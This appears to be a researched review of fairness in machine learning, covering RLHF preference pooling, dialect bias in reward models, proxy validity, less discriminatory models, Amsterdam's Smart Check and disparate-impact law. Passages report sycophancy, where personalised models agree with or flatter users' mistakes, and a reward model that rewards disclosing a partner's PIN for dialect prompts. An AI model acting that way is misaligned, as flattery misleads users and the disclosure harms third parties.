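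Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 to the other 80%, who find it annoying. Including it is worth 1.2 points on average, but four out of five users would vote against it. With a weight of 0.1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to mention the grant or omit it would, after tuning, mention it about once in a million answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average value from such comparisons, however many it gets. They also find that the fitted rewards do rank answers by average value if differences between raters act like the same random noise on every answer.

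### Limits of a single reward, and max-min training

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say that RLHF tunes a model for a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. To measure how much average value this can lose, they calculate the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value a method delivers. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and a rater choosing between an answer worth 1 and one worth 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each rater supplies one comparison, then for any method there is some population where this ratio is about 2.5. When raters choose very consistently, RLHF's worst-case ratio is at least about twice the lowest that any method can achieve, and the penalty RLHF applies for moving away from the starting model can make it far worse.

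A method called Nash learning reaches the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head votes, instead of fitting rewards. Without a penalty, it would always choose a in the three-answer example. It would also do so in the 60/40 example, so a guarantee about average value does not protect the 40%.

Chakraborty and colleagues ask instead how far the tuned model must fall short for one particular group. With the technical constants collected into c, their lower limit is:

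shortfall ≥ c · ε · (1 − η) / λ²

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and η is its share of the raters. Small groups with distinctive preferences have the largest guaranteed shortfall. When a group shrinks from half the raters to a tenth, 1 − η rises only from 0.5 to 0.9, so group size matters less in the formula than it did in the team's tests. In these tests, the team had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different preferences and trained one reward model on mixtures of the two.

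| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At two to one, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss.

Their remedy, max-min training, adapts worst-group training to rewards. To sort raters into a chosen number of clusters, it assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its cluster, and repeats both steps. It then trains the language model at each step on the reward of whichever cluster is currently worst off. Raters don't have to state their race or income, but the data must record which rater made which choice.

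In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, again with GPT-4 as the judge, the max-min version beat the untuned model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A version tuned with a single reward, trained on equal numbers of raters from each group, won 56% and 52% of the time. The test used only 50 instructions, so the 8-point gap for the second group is about four answers. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced cheerful, long reviews, while max-min training produced cheerful, short ones.

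That experiment favoured max-min training, because a review can be both cheerful and short. The task is harder when one group's gain is another's loss. Max-min training also has to compare rewards across groups, but a Bradley–Terry fit determines only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward in one group would leave the fitted model's predictions unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off, so the designers have to choose a common scale.

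### Dialect and identity in real reward models

Simulated raters can show how pooling works, but finding out how existing reward models affect real groups requires testing those models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They translated 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, from standard American English, using rules that speakers had checked. Every model became less accurate at picking the preferred answer, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

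Some of the errors concerned safety. One reward model preferred the refusal when a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the answer that gave out a number when the same question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. This is less clearly a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that didn't. The preference also largely disappeared on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. On these pairs, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. Those texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they differ from what reward models normally score, but the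 rule-based translations behind the first result may have sounded unnatural.

A newer test points to a smaller and less consistent effect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in the dialect. In one family of models, further training on instructions reversed the preference instead of removing it. The two studies measure different things, since Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer and Yang changed only the dialect of the question.

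*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a recent reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt presented the person as white or male. A fixed bonus for one kind of prompt has no effect on tuning, because it raises the score of every possible answer to that prompt equally and cancels out of the policy formula. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, which does affect tuning because it rewards the language model for answering differently depending on the person's race or gender.

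Reward models that do well on benchmarks can still be biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones. It also reports that these opposite tendencies cancel in an overall score, much as opposite disparities did in the pooled hiring audits. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning image generators against reward models led them to sexualise women disproportionately and to depict a less diverse range of people.

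### Separating the pooling from the raters

Some of these disparities would remain even if the raters were a perfect sample of the public. The disappearance of the 40% minority's answer, the win for answer b and the loss of information about how much people care all result from fitting one reward and then maximising it. Recruiting more minority raters until they made up 60% of the pool would only make the majority's answer disappear instead.

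Other disparities depend on who the raters were. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation, changing the mix of raters while keeping the method fixed lowered minority accuracy from 70.4% to 42%. In the test of tuned models, changing the groups from equal sizes to a ten-to-one ratio lowered the minority's win rate from 52% to 45%. Keeping the groups equal and switching to max-min training raised it from 52% to 60%. In this small test, the mix of raters and the training method mattered about equally.

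Pooling doesn't explain the dialect results well. Mire and colleagues kept the same human preferences for both versions of each prompt, so there was no disagreement between dialect groups to average away. They found little African American Language in the preference data and suggest this partly explains the lower accuracy.

The starting model is another source of bias, separate from the raters and the pooling. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained reward models on the same comparisons but built them on different language models. Differences in values between the Llama and Gemma families persisted. Yang found that nine untuned models all predicted text in African American Language less well than the same content in standard English, giving each token a probability about 1.75 times lower on average. Raters wouldn't have caused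 such a gap, though more representative raters might offset it.

The opinions a reward model favours are not enough to identify its raters' backgrounds. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with opinion surveys and found that the models' preferences best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. The groups ranked similarly across models, which could be due to shared data, shared starting models or the survey questions themselves.

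### Separate rewards for different people

If one reward can't represent everyone, a developer can fit several. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds each rater's reward as a weighted mixture of a few basic ones. Suppose there are two basic rewards, one favouring brevity and the other detail. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would then get shorter answers than a rater with the reverse. Only the weights are personal, so fitting them for a new user takes far fewer comparisons than training a whole reward model.

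Some users will still supply more information than others. Developers save money by having AI systems imitate raters, but Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that the imitations are less accurate for some people. Their method collects a limited number of real human answers where each one adds most to an overall measure of welfare, which can give priority to people the AI imitates poorly.

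Personalisation carries risks that a single reward avoids. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that a system can infer political views, health problems and sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences about style. It also acknowledges that people develop their values partly by meeting ideas they didn't ask for, and a system that satisfies their present preferences too well may prevent this.

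Personalised models can also become sycophantic, agreeing with users whether or not they are right. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains why a check on the overall mix of answers would miss this. In the 60/40 example, a model that tells every user what they already think gives answer a to 60% of people and answer b to 40%, so its answers match the population exactly even though nobody sees the other view.

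### Minority preferences that should not be served

A minority of raters may prefer an answer because it is false, cruel or dangerous. The rules for combining preferences differ greatly in how they treat such a group. The table assumes an even start and two groups that value their favourite answers equally.

| Share of answers that are a | If 60% prefer a | If 99% prefer a |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning, penalty weight 0.1 | 98% | Almost 100% |
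| Matching the raters' split | 60% | 99% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Max-min training | 50% | 50% |

Max-min training would make the model give the answer preferred by the 1% half the time. If that answer, b, says that vaccines cause autism, even the 1 in 100 that matching allows is too many, and most people would want the collapse to the majority answer that hurts minorities in other cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise the Borda count for giving too little weight to strong preferences, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

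The objection is less convincing as a defence of the single reward, because the majority of raters can also be wrong. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* cites evidence that raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with their mistakes to a correct one that contradicts them. If most raters do this, a rule that follows the majority would train the model to flatter them.

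Accounting for disagreement can also make a model safer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of judgements about helpfulness and harm, without labelling which was which. Given pairs of answers to prompts designed to defeat safety training, the standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. An alternative model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer and uses the low end of that range, so an answer that is very good by one standard but terrible by the other gets a low score. This cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

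A developer could therefore rule out some answers before combining preferences about the rest. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* includes a democratic filtering stage between fitting the personal rewards and choosing a jury of them. The filter would keep false medical claims out of max-min training, which could still protect people who want shorter answers or information about grants. The filter also needs a rule for settling disagreements about what to exclude. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to serve diverse preferences must state whose preferences define success.

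## Testing and changing a design choice

Deciding whose preferences define success is a design choice, and so is deciding to predict cost instead of illness. A team can test such choices before anyone depends on the system. The fixed-data test described earlier compares two settings, and the same method works for a longer list:

1. State the construct in a sentence, and note who would disagree with it. The extra-care programme might aim to find the sickest patients, or the patients a nurse could help most.
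2. List the targets that the records could supply and, for each one, the possible objectives, time horizons and thresholds.
3. Train a model for each option on the same records, and repeat this several times.
4. Choose the available outcome closest to the construct, and compare groups on it among people the models have not seen.
5. Report what each option costs in money, accuracy and mistakes, and who bears those costs. Include the option of using no model.

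The fourth step is easy to get wrong. When Obermeyer and colleagues retrained a health care model on three targets, each version did best on the target it was trained on, so a team that judges every option by total cost will tend to choose the model trained on total cost. The team needs to judge the models by an outcome that none of them was trained on, such as laboratory results or a nurse's assessment. If that outcome is too expensive to record for everyone, the team can record it for a random sample, as the IRS does with its random audits.

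Trying other targets can take little extra work. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out that developers can often make a new target by combining or transforming data they already have. For example, predicting how much tax a person underreported, instead of whether they underreported any, required no new audits.

### Checking that a proxy measures the construct

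Psychologists and education researchers have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. One check is reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree if the thing being measured hasn't changed. Many US school districts, for example, rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

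The UK's Universal Credit benefit system would have failed a similar check. It added up each claimant's wages over a one-month period that began when they made their claim. Someone who received monthly wages of £1,000 on 30 March and 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Repeating the calculation with a different starting date would have revealed the error.

A reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of validity. The table applies them to predicted cost as a measure of need for care.

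| Kind of validity | Question | Predicted cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since very sick patients tend to cost more |
| Content | Does the proxy cover the construct and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A team could compare it with nurses' assessments |
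| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | Yes, it picks up racial differences in past spending |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the designers left out? | Poorly, since Black and White patients with equal predicted costs differed in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? | A team could check whether it shows greater need among poorer people, who tend to be sicker |
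| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Sicker Black patients miss out on places |

Agreement between measures is reassuring only if they don't share a fault. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores that treat arrests as crimes, because policing affects all of them in the same way. The same caution applies to using language models to judge other models' answers, which is the subject of *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). The max-min experiments used a language model as a judge, so their results would be more convincing if people from the groups concerned agreed with its verdicts.

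Jacobs and Wallach regard fairness as a construct that people understand in different ways. They argue that the COMPAS dispute, over whether to require equal error rates or scores that mean the same thing for everyone, is a disagreement about values. They also argue that presenting it as a choice between formulas makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

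After a team has settled on a target, it may still find many models that predict it equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) takes its definition from Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who describe models that are equally accurate at a task but differ internally. These models can also make errors about different people.

| | Model 1, men | Model 1, women | Model 2, men | Model 2, women |
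|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved, would not repay | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Both models are right 80% of the time for men and for women. But most of model 1's mistakes about men are loans it should have refused, while most of its mistakes about women are loans it should have approved. Model 1's impact ratio is 0.67, and model 2's is 1.

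Small changes, such as a different order of training examples, can determine which of the two models a team gets. A team that checks only accuracy won't know which one it has. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from the equally good ones may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one. Listing all the equally good models is generally infeasible.

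US lawyers use the term "less discriminatory alternative" for a practice that meets the same business need with less disparity. To find a model that does this, a developer can train many candidates with different features and settings, discard those that are not accurate enough, and pick the one with the smallest disparity. The developer then has to check the result on new data. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different model families as well as variants within one family.

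Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. By trying different combinations of features and settings, it found several models with smaller disparities and performance within the margin of uncertainty around that of Upstart's own model. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying that the alternative would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate. The process took almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

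### When to stop searching

Critics of such searches object that a firm could always train one more model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for stopping. The firm sets a value b for each unit of disparity it removes, and compares the expected benefit of another model with the cost c of training it. It can stop when:

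b × expected reduction in disparity ≤ c

The expected reduction shrinks as the firm trains more models. If every model comes from the same random procedure, the chance that the next one beats all n before it is 1/(n + 1), or about 9% after 10 models and 1.6% after 60. The firm doesn't know how large an improvement to expect, so Hays and colleagues' method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. On credit and housing data, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. At that point, a firm would do better to try different features or data than to keep retraining.

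Differences in base rates also limit what a search can achieve. Suppose two groups of 500 people apply for loans, and 50% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. A perfectly accurate model would approve only the people who would repay, so its approval rates would be 50% and 30%. Making the rates equal requires at least 100 mistakes, for instance approving 100 people in the second group who won't repay, so a model with equal rates can be at most 90% accurate.

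In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove a more general version of this limit but argue that it rarely matters, because few real models are accurate enough to reach it. Their argument shows only that a fairer, equally accurate rule exists in principle, and the available features may not be good enough to learn it. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a firm with full information about the population could efficiently find a model that is nearly as good.

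A more practical problem is that a model may look fair only on the data used to choose it. Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example, a lending rule that approves only the people who repaid in an old dataset but approves everyone in a new one. It has perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second, but is useless to a lender. In their test on census data, picking the least disparate of up to 100 retrained models reduced disparity on new data with no loss of performance. But as the number of candidates grew, the chosen model was less likely to be the least disparate on new data.

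Searches among equally accurate models usually keep the original target. If a firm requires every alternative to predict cost equally well, it will reject a model that predicts illness instead, even if that model finds sicker patients. Choosing between equally accurate models therefore can't replace first deciding what to predict.

### How lenders search in practice

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people, including lenders' engineers and lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Most described a narrow search, in which a team removes one feature at a time and retrains the model. A few trained thousands of candidate models and accepted a 1% to 2% loss in performance.

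Many firms would accept almost no loss of accuracy. One participant said that modellers often treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another pointed out that the same firms let models deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining them, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Executives make the final decision and can overrule the fair-lending team.

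Lenders also tend to keep data on race away from the people who build models, because using it might count as intentional discrimination. One engineer said that builders could therefore learn they had to change a model without seeing the analysis that explained why. Some firms now let builders run an automatic bias check but limit the number of runs, so that nobody can use it to work out applicants' race.

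### How much accuracy fairness costs

*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) says that researchers generally accept a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although its size depends on the context. Some of the best evidence that it can be very small comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four tasks in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or projects:

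- offering mental health support to people at risk of returning to jail
- inspecting unsafe housing
- supporting pupils likely to leave school
- helping teachers' fundraising appeals that might fail.

The researchers measured fairness by recall (the true positive rate), which here is the share of cases in need that the programme reaches. Before correction, the jail model's recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and some gaps in the school data were far larger. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to make recall equal, without changing the total number of places. This greatly reduced the gaps on later data. Precision, the share of places that went to cases in need, changed by less than 1 percentage point in every task.

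An invented example shows why the loss can be so small. A programme has 100 places. Group A has 200 people in need and group B has 100.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Places, one threshold | 80 | 20 |
| People in need reached | 48 (24%) | 12 (12%) |
| Places, separate thresholds | 67 | 33 |
| People in need reached | 40 (20%) | 20 (20%) |

The programme reaches 60 people in need with or without the change, because about 60% of the people near the threshold in both groups are in need. If only 40% of the next people in group B were in need, the programme would reach about three fewer people in need after moving 13 places to that group. Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss where a programme has more places, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. Their method also uses group membership to make decisions, which many US lenders believe they can't legally do.

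In property tax, more accurate assessments are often fairer too. Assessors who know little about individual houses tend to value cheap ones too high and expensive ones too low. If an assessor values a $100,000 house at $140,000 and a $500,000 house at $450,000, a 1% tax takes 1.4% of the first house's true value and 0.9% of the second's. Better information corrects both errors. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examines 26 million sales across 95% of US counties. When property features were added to simulated assessment models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

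Fairness in that study means that owners pay tax in proportion to their homes' value, which perfect predictions would fully achieve. However, perfect predictions produce unequal selection rates whenever base rates differ. Smith and colleagues also cite studies that found a trade-off in criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and advertising.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found larger losses of accuracy than Rodolfa and colleagues did. Narla tested a standard method that sets a separate threshold for each group after training, using eight evaluations in areas such as lending, health care and education. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 16 percentage points. The method narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been over 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been under 5 points. The five failures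 among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either ignored very small groups or set the thresholds on separate data, so they probably had more to do with measurement than with the method.

The two sets of results are compatible. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall among the few people at the top of a list, whereas Narla's method classified everyone and often had to equalise selection rates. It also chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives positives and negatives equal weight, so some of the loss in ordinary accuracy may come from that change of objective. A team therefore can't assume that making a system fairer will greatly reduce its accuracy or leave it unchanged, and has to measure the effect in its own setting.

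The measured effect on accuracy also depends on the labels. If group B's past treatment costs understate its need, giving its sicker patients more places will look like a loss of accuracy when a team checks predictions against those costs, but could look like a gain when the team checks them against need.

A narrower gap between groups may not help anyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes how some methods level down, which means they narrow the gap by making results worse for the better-served group. If recall falls from 80% to 60% in group A and stays at 60% in group B, the gap closes, but the programme reaches fewer people in need. A report should therefore give each group's results before and after the change, as well as the gap.

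### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a model for checking welfare applications that would avoid bias and do better than the city's caseworkers. It wanted to investigate fewer people while rejecting a higher share of those it investigated. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and asked the city to run tests on its data.

The model, Smart Check, scored each application using 15 features, none of which directly recorded gender, race or other legally protected characteristics. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The model was built to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label based on past investigations. The city acknowledged that people could interpret this label differently.

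The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

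The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But that measure depends partly on how many people in each group have done nothing wrong. It shows non-Dutch applicants at a 29% disadvantage, whereas the false positive rate in the last row shows that, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants.

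The gap was larger for non-Western nationals, who were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, the city changed the weights of the training examples. It gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among investigation-worthy applications, and did the reverse among the rest. For instance, if 40 of 100 Western nationals and 60 of 100 non-Western nationals were investigation-worthy, weights of 1.25 and 0.83 would make both groups count as 50. On past applications, the new version wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. However, it widened a gap that disadvantaged full-time parents, and the city tried to correct only for nationality.

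From June to August 2023 the city used this version on all new applications. The model was now biased against different groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city also investigated more people than before, but the share of investigations that found a problem hardly changed. It shelved the model in November 2023.

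Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training examples were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the new disparities, whose cause remains uncertain. When the city reran parts of its earlier analysis for the newsroom, it couldn't fully reproduce its results.

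City officials had believed they could prevent fraud while protecting people's rights, according to the Pulitzer Center, but the pilot convinced them that the system was not fair and effective. More accurate predictions can reduce bias by several definitions at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But Smart Check's predictions didn't improve, and reweighting mainly moved its mistakes from some people to others.

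Before the pilot, the caseworkers had also shown bias, wrongly investigating women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones. Because the model replaced them completely during the pilot, the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. Sending a random share of applications to caseworkers would have provided some.

### A fair score for the wrong purpose

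Even if Smart Check had treated every group equally, people could still have objected to the investigations it led to. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit can make an unequal policy look sound if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective. They call this "bias laundering" and point out that the hospital algorithm was good at predicting the wrong thing.

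They propose that audits also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors and who can challenge its decisions. To answer the first question, an institution would have to name its proxies, explain why it chose them and say what it would do without automation.

An auditor can record which alternatives officials considered and who took part in the choice, which gives elected politicians and the people affected something specific to dispute. But the auditor has no authority to decide how strictly a city should police welfare. Black, Koepke and colleagues concede a related limit to their own proposal, since finding a less discriminatory model doesn't justify using an algorithm where a firm shouldn't use one at all.

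### What the law covers

Legal rules differ in which causes of a disparity they cover. In a 2026 paper, Edwin Eboigbe distinguishes three causes that people often group together as "AI bias", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026).

| Cause | Example | Legal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Someone deliberately writes a discriminatory rule | Disparate treatment, which covers intentional discrimination |
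| Data | A system learns a pattern from skewed records | Disparate impact, which covers neutral practices with unequal effects |
| Design | Nobody tests a choice of features or objective for discrimination | A duty to investigate, which is still underdeveloped |

Most of the cases in the earlier sections fall at least partly into the third row. The categories overlap, though. For example, predicting cost is a design choice, but it causes a disparity because of a pattern in the data. US disparate impact law can also apply to design choices, because a case starts from unequal results, whatever caused them.

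In such a case, the plaintiff first has to show that a practice has a disparate impact, and the firm then has to show a business justification. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the same purpose with less disparity. Laufer and colleagues note that a plaintiff could also challenge the target or the dataset. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes a complaint against the insurer State Farm in which one question is whether the company could process claims at least as validly with less discriminatory impact.

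Plaintiffs rarely have the data or the money to build an alternative model. Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that firms should have to show that they made a reasonable search for alternatives before using a model with a disparate impact. They base this partly on older court decisions that required employers to show no acceptable alternative existed. Other decisions place that burden on plaintiffs, and courts disagree about how much extra cost a firm must accept.

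The US government has since moved in the opposite direction. Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, removed the disparate impact test that had been in its credit rules since 1977. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. The agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports.

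Neither step repeals an act of Congress. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue on that basis. For credit, the agency now says the statute doesn't allow such claims, but according to Black, Bogen and colleagues, courts have consistently found that it does. It is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

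The change could still affect lenders' behaviour before any court rules. In the lending interviews, participants said regular examinations by regulators influenced their work more than the risk of lawsuits did. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". If examiners no longer ask about disparate impact, lenders have less reason to look for alternatives.

New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023. The audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they can detect a disparity whatever its cause. But the law sets no maximum disparity and doesn't require an employer to justify the tool's target or test another one. Pooling results from many jobs can also hide disparities in particular jobs, as the pymetrics case showed.

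The EU AI Act deals more directly with design. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, must check their data for gaps and possible bias, and state what they assume the data measure. They must also document what the system optimises for and why they made their main design choices. Regulators could then see when a system uses a target such as cost, although the Act doesn't require developers to retrain a model on other targets and compare the results.

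Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on people's rights. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act encourages them to involve affected groups "where appropriate" but doesn't always require it. In the US, a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations document a system's purpose and decide whether AI is suitable at all.

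The EU's duties for high-risk AI are not yet in force. An amendment has postponed them from August 2026, the date given in older papers, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Ragnedda and Ruiu want the EU to use the extra time to improve the assessments, and suggest requiring affected groups to participate in them for important public uses.
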